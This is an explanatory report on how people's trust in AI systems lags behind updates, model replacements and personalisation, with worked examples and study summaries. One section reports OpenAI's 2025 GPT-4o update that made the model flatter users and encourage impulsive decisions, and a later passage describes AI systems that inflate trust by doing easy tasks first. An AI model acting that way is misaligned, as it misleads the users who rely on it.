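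Higher stakes can also increase reliance when someone thinks the system is more accurate than she is. She may not bother to set it up for an unimportant job, but may find it worth the effort when a mistake would be serious. So if most people in an experiment favour their own judgment, raising the stakes should reduce reliance on average. Roughly in line with this, Schwark and colleagues found that people relied more on their own abilities when searches labelled as difficult also carried higher rewards.

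### Equal trust, different choices

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley wrote that trust, workload and risk interact, and that people differ so much that it is hard to predict whether they will use automation. We can see why by comparing two people whose trust is always the same.

Suppose the bookkeeper and a colleague each sort claims with their own copy of the program, and both copies develop the same fault. As in the first section, both check the program's results every week, even while they sort by hand, and their trust moves a fifth of the way towards its latest performance. After the repair, their trust rises from 62 towards 95 at the same pace. The only difference is that the bookkeeper gets 85 of 100 claims right by hand, while her colleague gets 95.

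In quiet weeks, the program saves each of them £20 worth of time per 100 claims. An error costs £2, so the time saved makes up for ten errors. The bookkeeper therefore uses the program when her trust is above 75, and her colleague uses it when his is above 85. In busy weeks, the time saved is worth £80. Before an audit, an error costs £10. The last two columns show when each of them starts using the repaired program again, if conditions stay the same after the fault begins.

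| Conditions | Time saved | Cost of an error | Bookkeeper returns | Colleague returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | £20 | £2 | week 3 | week 6 |
| Busy | £80 | £2 | never left | never left |
| Quiet, before an audit | £20 | £10 | week 5 | week 13 |
| Busy, before an audit | £80 | £10 | week 3 | week 7 |

When they are busy and errors matter little, the bookkeeper and the colleague both keep using the program throughout the fault, although their trust in it falls to 62 and both know they are more accurate than it is. In quiet weeks before an audit, the colleague starts using the program again eight weeks after the bookkeeper does. Someone who judged their trust by their behaviour would conclude that the colleague's had recovered much more slowly, although both would have reported the same level of trust every week if asked.

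## What happens when an AI system changes while people are using it?

So far the bookkeeper's program has got worse and then better at one job, and she could track both changes by counting errors. Many changes in AI products are harder to track. A provider may improve a system a little each week, replace its model overnight or let it adapt to each user. The bookkeeper may also see more errors because her own work has changed, even though the program hasn't.

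Which mistake people are likely to make depends partly on what they can see of the change:

| What changes | What the user sees | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The system improves gradually | slightly fewer errors each week, or nothing if she has stopped using it | avoiding a system that is now good enough |
| The provider replaces the model | perhaps an announcement, then different errors from before | relying on it for a task it has become worse at |
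| The system adapts to her | answers that suit her better, whether or not they are more accurate | relying on it more as it repeats her own errors |
| She brings different tasks | more or fewer errors from the same system | trusting it on new tasks because of the old ones, or blaming it for tasks that got harder |

The evidence is stronger for some of these mistakes than for others. The finding that people are slow to return to an improved system comes from older automation, so applying it to chatbots is an extrapolation. Direct evidence shows that people do worse for a time when AI advice changes, but it comes mainly from games and simple prediction tasks. The mistake listed for personalisation is largely an inference.

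### How often do AI systems change?

In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported how long each top-ranked language model had kept its lead. Epoch ranks models by an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 to February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Since September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year.

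Most people's systems change less often than every seven weeks, because the leaders come from different companies and Epoch AI counts any increase in the score, however small, as a new leader. Its list of release dates better shows how often customers who stay with one company see a new version. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 in between, or about one new version every nine weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus versions 4.5 to 4.8 six to ten weeks apart.

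A newer version isn't always better. GPT-5.1 scored 149.8 on the index, effectively the same as GPT-5's 150.0.

At this pace, trust may not have time to catch up. Each week, the bookkeeper's trust closes a fifth of the remaining gap between it and the program's performance, so 21% of the original gap is left after seven weeks. For someone whose trust closes a tenth of the gap each week, nearly half is left. If another version then arrives with different strengths, both people start adjusting again from an opinion that was already out of date.

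### Gradual improvement

Suppose the bookkeeper tests an expense program every week. It starts by getting 60 of 100 claims right and improves by one point a week. Her trust soon settles four points below the program's accuracy, about four weeks behind, and stays there while the program keeps improving. Someone who gives every past result equal weight falls much further behind. After 30 weeks the program gets 90 claims right, but he expects it to get about 75.

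Both of them at least keep testing, but a person who gave up on the program in the first week sees none of the improvement, just as the operator in Gao and Lee's simulation learned nothing about a hidden controller. She may hear that the program has improved, but providers say that about nearly every new version, so she learns little from hearing it.

The best evidence for this mistake still comes from studies of laboratory aids. In Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment, trust even fell as an aid improved from 50% correct to 100% correct, although participants never learned which of its answers were right. People who tried an early chatbot and dismissed it may be making a similar mistake today, but we can't infer from that experiment, which used coloured squares, how many people do this or how long they stay away.

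### When a more accurate update makes the team worse

An update can also do harm even when it makes a system more accurate on average. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will have to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she keeps relying on its predictions for them.

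In software, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to what users have learned. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors, and a score of 0 means it fails on every case the old version got right.

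Suppose the bookkeeper has 60 domestic claims and 40 foreign ones. Her program sorts all the domestic claims correctly but only half of the foreign ones. She has learned this, so she lets it sort the domestic claims and sorts the foreign ones herself, without errors. All 100 claims are then sorted correctly. The table shows what happens if she keeps working this way after each of three possible updates.

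| Version | Domestic right, of 60 | Foreign right, of 40 | Program alone | Compatibility | Program and bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 20 | 80 | – | 100 |
| Update A | 52 | 38 | 90 | 0.90 | 92 |
| Update B | 60 | 30 | 90 | 0.90 | 100 |
| Update C | 60 | 25 | 85 | 1.00 | 100 |

Update A still correctly handles the 20 foreign claims that the old version got right, but it gets wrong eight domestic claims that the old version handled correctly. It therefore keeps 72 of the old version's 80 correct answers. Update A is ten percentage points more accurate overall than the old version, but the bookkeeper now lets eight errors through.

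Update B has the same accuracy and compatibility score as A, but its eight new errors are all on foreign claims, which the bookkeeper sorts herself, so they do no harm. The score counts all new errors equally. Bansal and colleagues propose a stricter standard, a "locally compatible" update, which makes no new errors on the cases where a particular user trusts the system. By that standard, B is compatible with the bookkeeper's habits and A isn't. But a provider with many customers rarely knows which cases each of them trusts the system to handle.

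To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which online workers decided whether boxes were defective. An AI gave recommendations that were right 80% of the time. Its errors followed a rule that people could learn, such as failing on blue squares. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%.

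For some workers, the updated AI made only some of its old errors, for example only those on small blue squares, and these workers did better after the update. Others got an AI that failed on boxes it used to judge correctly, and they did worse than workers whose AI had never changed, because they had to learn a new rule.

Following an outdated rule can cost someone most of her earnings. Before the update, a person who knew exactly when the AI failed would earn 3.2 cents per box on average. If all of the updated AI's errors were new and she kept to her old rule, she would earn 0.2 cents. She would earn 1 cent if she ignored what she had learned and accepted every recommendation.

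Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. More data always improved overall performance, but the new versions kept only 40 to 76% of the old versions' correct predictions.

Their remedy is to add a penalty during training for errors on cases the old version got right. With a penalty weight of 2, such an error counts three times as much as one the old version also made. Compatibility could be improved a good deal with little loss of accuracy, but reaching high compatibility meant losing much more.

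These classifiers are very small by today's standards, and decisions about the boxes didn't affect anyone's health. The same problem can occur with any type of AI, because any update can introduce errors where a user has stopped checking. The experiment can't show how often updates to current chatbots do this or how much it harms their users.

### What do people do when a new version arrives?

Language models can behave differently from one version to the next. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tested models in mid-2024 to see whether they favoured algorithms or human experts, then repeated the tests in January 2026 with newer models from the same families. The newer models had almost no preference on average and were better at betting on whichever side had the stronger record. Someone who had learned how the older models judge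 advice would have had to learn how the newer ones do.

People seem to start exploring again when they know a model is new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) compared the chats of 246 people before and after they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By their last few sessions with the old model, they had settled into fixed ways of phrasing their requests. After the switch, their phrasing varied about as much as that of new chatbot users.

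This evidence comes from real chatbot use, although both models are old, and it counts against the idea that habits always carry over unchanged. But these people had chosen to try a model with a new name, so they expected a difference. Their phrasing is also weak evidence about their trust, since someone can phrase requests differently and still believe whatever the chatbot answers.

A silent update gives users no such prompt to explore. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to tell how a model's reasoning has changed between versions. It argues that users therefore take longer to correct their understanding of the system and make avoidable errors in the meantime. It also suggests that some users will defer to a new version because they assume newer means better, or because they are too tired to work out again how the system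 behaves. The paper makes these arguments about medical and similar systems, and it reports no experiment of its own measuring how much longer the adjustment takes.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports that users often keep trusting a system even after an update makes it perform worse. This is consistent with trust inertia, but it could have a simpler explanation. Users may not notice a small drop in performance if nobody shows them the results.

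Even a change in how an AI expresses confidence can mislead users who learned from the old version. If one version writes "I'm fairly sure" when it is right nine times in ten, and the next does so when it is right six times in ten, a user who learned the first meaning will trust the second too much. People can learn what such signals mean. In *Learning to Trust*, participants in all four conditions got better over time at judging from an AI's stated confidence whether it was right. After an unannounced update, though, users would first have to realise that the signal's meaning had changed.

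### When the advice gets worse partway through

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 participants in all. In one, a fairly direct test of changing accuracy, people received chess advice from an AI, and the quality of the advice dropped partway through. Their performance fell sharply and then partly recovered.

Liu scores such a decline by comparing people's later performance with their performance before the change. The score depends on both how far performance falls and how long it stays down. For example, two players might both drop to half their earlier level. If one returns to normal after the first of five blocks of games, her average shortfall is 10% and she scores 0.9, while a player who never improves has an average shortfall of 50% and scores 0.5.

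However, an incomplete recovery doesn't prove that trust was slow to change. Suppose a player finds the right move 80% of the time with good advice and 60% of the time alone. Once the advice becomes useless, the best she can do is ignore it and find 60%, which is three quarters of her earlier level. Liu counts people as recovered when they get back to 90% of their earlier level, so she would never recover by that measure even if she lost all trust in the AI at once. The sharp fall followed by improvement is better evidence of slow change, because it suggests people followed bad advice at first and then learned to resist it. There were only ten trials after the change, so we can't tell how much further they would have improved.

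In the reanalysed study on art, people who held up better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Someone who rejects all of an AI's advice looks resilient when it fails but gets no benefit when it works well. Similarly, users who learned to reject the AI after a bad update would not benefit from the provider's fix if they kept rejecting it.

### Trust as a hidden state

Liu's measure describes how well people perform, which leaves open what they think of the AI. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tried to infer trust from behaviour. Their hidden Markov model, published at the AI conference AAAI, assumes that a person is always in one of a few states of trust that nobody can observe directly. It has three parts:

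- an initial trust model, which gives the chance of starting in each state, based on the person's background and the first task;
- a trust dynamics model, which gives the chance of moving from one state to another, based on the current task and on what happened in the last one;
- a decision model, which gives the chance of accepting the AI's recommendation in each state.

In this model, trust inertia is the chance of staying in the same state. Each person's trust jumps rather than slides.

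Li and colleagues fitted the model to 245 online workers who guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Everyone did 20 tasks with an AI that was right on 15 of them, and learned the correct answer after each one. Workers earned 10 points for each correct decision and lost points for each wrong one, with some losing 5 and others 20.

A model with three states fitted best, and Li and colleagues called the states low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each accepted advice. This model predicted individual decisions better than the alternatives, which included a cost-benefit calculation and an accumulated-trust model like the one Akash and colleagues fitted to obstacle detection. The accumulated-trust model sometimes predicted the behaviour of the group as a whole equally well, but was significantly worse at predicting individuals.

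Higher stakes made trust more stable. With the 20-point penalty, the chance of staying in the same trust state from one task to the next was 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points higher. Raising that chance from 90% to 94%, for example, would lengthen the average stay from ten tasks to about 17. If this held for an AI that changes, people might be slowest to revise their trust where errors have the worst consequences.

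The effects of feedback were less clear-cut. The next table covers people who had just accepted the AI's advice. It shows how many percentage points more likely they were to move to each state if the advice was right than if it was wrong.

| Trust before | Low afterwards | Medium afterwards | High afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +19.3 | −23.4 | +4.1 |
| Medium | −11.5 | +12.4 | −0.9 |
| High | −7.4 | −7.5 | +14.9 |

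The last two rows make sense, since good advice protected people from losing trust. The first row is strange because people with low trust were more likely to stay in that state after accepting good advice than after accepting bad advice. They seldom accept advice, so the model may have had too few cases to learn from. The result is also a reminder that these states summarise behaviour, as nobody asked the workers how much they trusted the AI.

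Li and colleagues' model became significantly worse at predicting decisions when they removed the last result from either the trust dynamics or the decision model. A worker may therefore reject one recommendation after an error without having moved to a lower state of trust.

Li and colleagues did not test their model on an AI that changes, because every worker's AI was right 75% of the time. They also warn that the model may not work where people don't get immediate feedback, and chatbot users often wait for theirs.

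*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) collected 182 conversations that eight people had with language models over two weeks, and compared ratings they gave immediately with ratings they gave later. Their trust rating changed in 40 cases, falling in 32 and rising in eight. Between the two ratings, some people had run the code or cooked the recipe they were given, and others had checked the answer against another source.

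Trust changed late here because the evidence arrived late, a delay that operators in the juice plant didn't face. Someone who doesn't try a recipe until Saturday can't learn on Wednesday that it is bad, however quickly she changes her mind. But the downward trend needs confirming, because the study had only eight participants and collected several kinds of rating, and the result was only just significant (*p* = .045). Two weeks is also too short to follow people through many updates. Studies that follow programmers and their coding assistants from one version to the next seem to be even rarer.

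### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it worse but, to many users, more pleasant. The company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update made it "noticeably more sycophantic". The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

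The update combined several changes that, in OpenAI's early assessment, had each looked useful on their own. One was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance, and the release notes included too little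 about it.

This case reverses the usual problem with inertia. The bookkeeper can see when her program misfiles a ticket, and her trust may then fall quickly or slowly. But when a chatbot tells her that a doubtful tax deduction is a good idea, she sees an answer she likes. If she took that as a sign of quality, her trust would rise as the advice got worse. Someone who adjusted quickly would go wrong sooner than someone who adjusted slowly, so inertia would have given a little protection, at least over five days.

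That is an inference from OpenAI's account. The company didn't publish how people's trust or reliance changed during those days or after the rollback. Its account does show that users' approval can be a poor guide to whether an update is good for them. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

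People also could not tell from the name GPT-4o which version of the model they were using. By the time of this episode, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year, all under that name.

### A system that adapts to one person

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised more personalisation, to give users greater control over how ChatGPT behaves. Personalisation can make a system more useful, but it also makes the system harder to judge. If the bookkeeper's program adapts to her and her colleague's adapts to him, she can no longer learn much about her program from his experience.

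The program could also learn her mistakes. Suppose it gets 95 of 100 claims right before it adapts, she gets 85 right, and their errors are unrelated. They agree on about 81 claims. If the program learns to copy her choices perfectly, they agree on all 100, but it now gets only 85 right. If she judges it by how often it agrees with her, it will seem to have improved by 19 points, even though its accuracy has fallen by 10. Real systems won't copy anyone this closely, but any system that learns from a user's corrections could pick up some of that user's mistakes.

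OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

Updates can also be less disruptive when they are tailored to each user. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended Bansal and colleagues' method by fitting the penalty for new errors to each user, so that the update is more compatible with what that person has learned. In one test, this improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 12.7% on average, but the gain varied greatly between users. The "users" were categories of people in a data set, such as husbands and wives, so the test shows that the method can work on data but not that it helps anyone adjust to a new version.

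When a chatbot changes, people who use it for emotional support may lose more than accuracy. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that an update can alter a chatbot's style, memory and safeguards, and so change the relationship a user has come to depend on. Users usually can't influence or decline an update, and they get no record of what it changed. They might notice a different tone within minutes but still not know whether the advice is better or worse.

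### New tasks, same system

A chatbot's good record on a user's old tasks may not predict how well it will do on new ones. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about false statements by chatbots, participants often said their trust depended on the situation. One said they would never trust ChatGPT with important and complex questions in areas they knew nothing about. Only six people, or 3%, expressed unrestricted trust.

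After experiencing such errors, 49% said that their trust hadn't changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Unchanged trust could be inertia, but we would also expect it from people who already knew that chatbots make things up. Some of those who lost a lot of trust hadn't known this, and probably lost it during the survey, when they saw an example. The answers are also self-reported, and someone who says that she checks important answers may not do it when she is busy.

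Biswas and colleagues suggest that someone may carry high expectations from one task into a very different one. But the AI in their experiment didn't change during a task, so the results can't show how people react when both the system and the task change.

That combination is probably common, because people give harder work to better tools. Suppose the bookkeeper's program gets 99% of domestic claims and 70% of foreign ones right, and one claim in ten is foreign. It makes about four errors per 100 claims. If half of her claims become foreign, it makes more than 15, and she may think an update has damaged the program even though it hasn't changed.

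Now suppose an update does raise the system's accuracy on foreign claims to 85%, so she starts giving it the foreign claims she used to sort herself, until they make up half of its work. It now makes eight errors in 100 claims, twice as many as before the update. If she only counts errors, she will wrongly conclude that the update made the system worse.

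## What helps trust follow current performance?

If the bookkeeper's program works well again but she still sorts her claims by hand, the right remedy depends on why. If she can't tell the program's good results from its bad ones, she needs a clearer display or the correct answers. If she expected perfection and took one error as proof that the program was broken, better information at the start would have helped. If she no longer sees its answers, she needs a safe way to look at them. And if she already trusts the program but has settled into a routine, none of these remedies will get her to use it again.

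### Showing how confident the system is

People can't judge from an overall accuracy figure whether to accept a particular answer. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue that people need to recalibrate their reliance when a system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information. To do so, they need information that changes along with the system, like the sound that reduced inertia in the juice plant.

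McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that continually updated pilots on a decision aid's confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with the aid, a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots saw the display, while the other half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working.

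Such a display can help even if the system does not improve. Suppose the bookkeeper's program sorts 80 of 100 claims correctly and she sorts 85. If she knows only these totals, she should do all the sorting herself. But if the program marks 70 claims as high-confidence and gets 95% of those right, but only 45% of the other 30, she can accept the 70 and sort the 30 by hand. About 92 of the 100 claims will then be correct.

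She gains only if she is better than the program at the claims it often gets wrong. If she also gets only 45% of those 30 right, taking them over doesn't improve the result. This may be one reason for a finding that Biswas and colleagues note in their review of earlier work, that confidence displays can calibrate trust without improving the joint result.

People can also respond to a confidence label without getting better at spotting errors. In one experiment, participants saw on each trial whether the automation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. They decided more slowly and reported a higher workload. Overall, the label didn't make their use of the automation more accurate.

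The confidence figure may also be misleading. An image classifier gives each possible label a probability, and designers often present the highest one as its confidence, although it can be high even when the label is wrong. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, 2025) suspect that this is why showing a classifier's confidence didn't increase trust in an earlier experiment by Ingram and colleagues.

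Wrong information can be worse than none. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes another icing experiment, in which nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's status and nine had a display of commands to follow. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots who received inaccurate information did worse than those without an aid, especially if it came as commands. An update that makes a system less accurate but leaves its stated confidence unchanged could do similar harm.

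### Warning people that their trust is wrong

A system could also warn people when they trust it too much or too little. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested such warnings on people who managed missions with uncrewed vehicles and agreed or disagreed with automated advice. When participants' trust was inappropriate, they saw a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. These messages didn't help them use the automation more accurately. Greater transparency did help, by letting them see more of how the system reached its advice. It also made decisions faster and reduced perceived workload.

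One explanation is that the message gave people no new information about what the automation could do. If the bookkeeper can't tell from the screen whether a claim is in the right account, looking longer won't help her. But warnings can work. Warmsley and colleagues describe a system by Okamura and Yamada that gave people cues when it detected too much or too little trust, which improved both trust and team performance.

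### Feedback on results

People who can't judge a system's answers need to find out which ones were right. In one experiment, 20 people identified targets using automation whose reliability changed by different amounts and for different lengths of time. Half of them got feedback on the automation's performance, and the other half got feedback on their own performance. Feedback on the automation helped people update their estimates of its reliability sooner, especially when the changes were large and long-lasting, but it made no difference to their trust ratings or their performance.

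In Gao and Lee's model, feedback changes a person's beliefs about the automation first and their trust later, so the scenarios may have been too short for trust to change. With ten people in each group, the researchers could also have missed a modest effect on trust. Still, correcting people's beliefs about a system may not be enough to change how much they trust it.

In Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment, trust kept falling as the aid became perfect, possibly because people lacked feedback. *Most people dont trust automation*, an account by one of the researchers, suggests that people who started with a faulty aid learned to ignore its recommendations and then checked it less and less. In that case, feedback would help only if it reached people who had stopped checking the aid. Biswas and colleagues also cite a study by Lu and Yin in which people with limited feedback used rules of thumb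 that led to both too much and too little reliance.

Feedback can also change reliance by changing self-confidence. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines trust and self-confidence in people using automation whose reliability changes. Suppose the bookkeeper expects the program to get 88 of 100 claims right and thinks she gets 90 right herself, but she really gets 85. Learning her real score would be enough to make her switch to the program, even if her trust in it stayed the same.

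### Explaining failures before they happen

Two driving-simulator experiments tested how trust in an automated car develops and whether people lose less trust after a malfunction if they know about it beforehand.

In one experiment, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway and overtook other vehicles seven times. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each manoeuvre. For 15 people, the car worked without a fault, and their trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7. For the other 16, it malfunctioned about halfway and went into a safe mode, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. These people lost trust but regained it by the next rating, and by the seventh manoeuvre the two groups' trust did not differ significantly.

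The car also twice asked every participant to take over because it had reached its limits. The first request lowered trust only briefly. After the second, trust fell and had not recovered by the end, but participants gave only one more rating once the car resumed driving.

The other experiment tested how information affected 47 people. Before practising, 23 of them learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and trigger the safe mode. The car then malfunctioned during their practice. The other 24 knew only that the car had a safe mode. During the main drive, the car malfunctioned for about half of each group.

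The table shows average trust among the people whose car malfunctioned during the main drive.

| Preparation | Before the malfunction | Just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction in practice, no reasons (first experiment) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Neither (second experiment) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction in practice and reasons (second experiment) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Only people who had both practised a malfunction and learned the reasons for it showed no significant dip in trust. The information also didn't noticeably lower trust before the main drive. Informed people rated their trust at 5.19 on average and uninformed people at 5.33, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

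The second experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of practice. But people in the first experiment had also practised a malfunction, without learning the reasons, and they still lost trust. This suggests that the explanation mattered, although the experiments differed in other ways. The evidence is also weak because the two groups in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 people. One group had a significant dip and the other didn't, but this doesn't prove that the dips differed in size.

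Steady trust isn't always well-calibrated. These drivers met a fault they had heard about, so they learned little from it. If an update made the same fault ten times as common, the explanation might lead people to excuse every failure. Advance information should therefore include how often failures happen. If the bookkeeper knows that her program normally misfiles about five of every 100 claims, she will have reason to worry when it misfiles 15.

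### Practising with failures and trial runs

Practice that includes failures can show people what a failure looks like and what to do about it. It can also make failures seem more common than they are, which may be why takeover decisions in Ayoub and colleagues' driving study were less accurate after ten failures than after ten successes. Training should therefore mix failures with successes, and trainers should say how much rarer failures are in normal use.

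A trial run helps people who have stopped using a system and therefore no longer see its results. The bookkeeper could sort a batch of claims by hand, run the program on the same batch, and compare the answers without filing the program's output. In the worked example of Gao and Lee's model, the operator stayed away from the controller for five steps instead of 157 when the repaired controller's performance was visible, though these figures are predictions based on assumed settings.

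The bookkeeper can compare her accuracy with the program's by checking only the claims on which they disagree. Suppose the program gets 95 of 100 claims right, she gets 85 right and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 19 claims, and when she looks up the correct answers, she will find that the program was right on about 14 and she was right on about four. She should do her own sorting first, because seeing the program's answers could influence hers.

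### Can a system estimate how much its user trusts it?

Some researchers want systems to estimate their users' trust and respond when it seems wrong. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) built a model that makes such estimates in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*. They used data from 340 people who played ten rounds of an online game, steering a penguin around obstacles with a mouse. Before each round, players chose whether to use an assistant that made the penguin respond more or less strongly to the mouse. This could help or hinder them, depending on how they steered. The assistant's setting changed after the fifth round.

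In the model, a player is always in one of four hidden states, which combine high or low trust with high or low self-confidence. Its inputs are whether she uses the assistant, whether she reports high or low self-confidence, whether her collisions and time have gone up or down, and how the assistant is set. The model uses these to update the probability of each state every round. Players also rated their trust, but the researchers used those ratings only to check the model's estimates.

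According to the fitted model, players in each state used the assistant this often:

| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | 50% | 89% |

A player's choice therefore reveals a lot about her trust if her self-confidence is high and almost nothing if it is low. The model starts with an 81% chance that she has high trust. If she turns the assistant off, that chance falls to 42% when she reports high self-confidence, but only to 80% when she reports low self-confidence.

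The nearly equal figures for players with low self-confidence also make it unclear what "trust" in the model represents for them. Williams and colleagues decided which hidden states to call high trust after fitting the model, partly by assuming that people with more trust use the assistant more. With figures of 51% and 50%, that assumption provides almost no basis for choosing.

Given one round in which a player reported high trust and another in which a player reported low trust, the model would correctly identify which was which about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for self-confidence is 62%. For predicting whether players would use the assistant, it is 72%, compared with 58% for a rule that subtracts reported self-confidence from reported trust. These figures come from the 340 people whose data the researchers used to fit the model, so it might do worse with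 new people. A system that acted on the model's estimates would often try to correct trust that was already appropriate.

Williams and colleagues leave the design of such a system to future work, but they suggest it could change what it shows people to help them judge whether they or the assistant caused a good or bad result. In their model, players with low trust and low self-confidence usually came to trust the assistant more after a clearly worse round. The researchers interpret this as a sign that these players blamed themselves. If the assistant had caused the poor result, a system could tell players so.

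### A system that decides when to request help

Warmsley and colleagues built a working system and tested it on 16 engineers and scientists from their employer, HRL Laboratories. The team has a patent pending on the technology. In each of two sessions, participants worked through 50 images with a classifier that was right 80% of the time. For each image, the screen showed whether the classifier needed help, and participants had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves. They then saw the classifier's answer and confidence, and rated their trust.

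In one session, the classifier's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen label. In the other, it came from a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. The table shows the averages for the first eight participants.

| In 50 images | Label's probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Times people took over when the classifier was right | 9.4 | 4.1 |
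| Classifier errors people let through | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy of person and classifier together | 90% | 95% |

Trust was about 34% higher with the trained self-assessment. For the other eight participants, the system also used a prediction of their trust to decide when to request help, and the difference was about 52%. But the system used this prediction in both sessions, so the experiment shows the value of better self-assessment, not of estimating trust. A small group of experts may also respond differently from the public.

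For the first eight participants, the system used a simpler rule. It requested help when the classifier's confidence was below 50%, lowered this threshold by five points whenever a participant refused a request, and raised it by five whenever a participant took over unasked. Ten refusals in a row would lower the threshold to zero and stop the requests, so a participant who trusted the classifier too much could lose the requests they most needed.

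### Could such a system win trust it hasn't earned?

Trust in the classifier rose by a third or more although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Warmsley and colleagues say they aren't trying to inflate trust, and that the increase is a by-product of calibrating it. Their results partly support this. People let through about half as many errors, so they weren't just accepting more of what the classifier produced. A classifier that asks for help at the right moments is also more useful than one that doesn't, even if both label the same number of images correctly. But a trust rating has no correct value, so the experiment can't show that trust ended up at the right level.

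Other designs are more open to the objection. Warmsley and colleagues describe a table-clearing robot, built by Chen and colleagues, that learned to move low-risk objects when people's trust in it was low. This built trust, but success with a plastic bottle is weak evidence that a robot can handle a wine glass. A company that profits when people use its AI could likewise have it do easy tasks first to gain their trust.

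Designers can avoid this by rewarding a system for calibrated trust rather than high trust. Williams and colleagues' model has no reward function to define which outcomes a system should pursue, so whoever builds on it has to add one. If trust is measured in expected correct claims, as before, and a bad update has cut the program's accuracy to 60, a reward for high trust would still push trust toward 100, while a reward for calibration would push it toward 60.

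The provider would then have to measure its program's accuracy and be willing to lower trust in its own product. An outside tester could check this by deliberately making the program worse and seeing whether the system lowers users' trust.

### What can users of a changing AI do?

People can apply some of the same remedies themselves without waiting for providers to build such systems, although only parts of this advice have experimental support.

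| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Keep some tasks with known answers | Partly tested: feedback on automation helped people update their estimates of its reliability sooner |
| Repeat them after an update | Inferred: users may not notice a silent change |
| Judge each kind of task separately | Partly tested: feedback on each component helped people distinguish them, but distrust still spread |
| Check more where errors cost more | Inferred from the costs of errors and of checking |

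The bookkeeper could keep 20 old claims whose correct accounts she knows and run them through the program after every update. If the program still gets 95% of such claims right, she should see about one error. If its accuracy has fallen to 60%, she should see about eight. If she treats five or more errors as a sign of a fault, she will miss a drop this large only about 5% of the time and almost never raise a false alarm.

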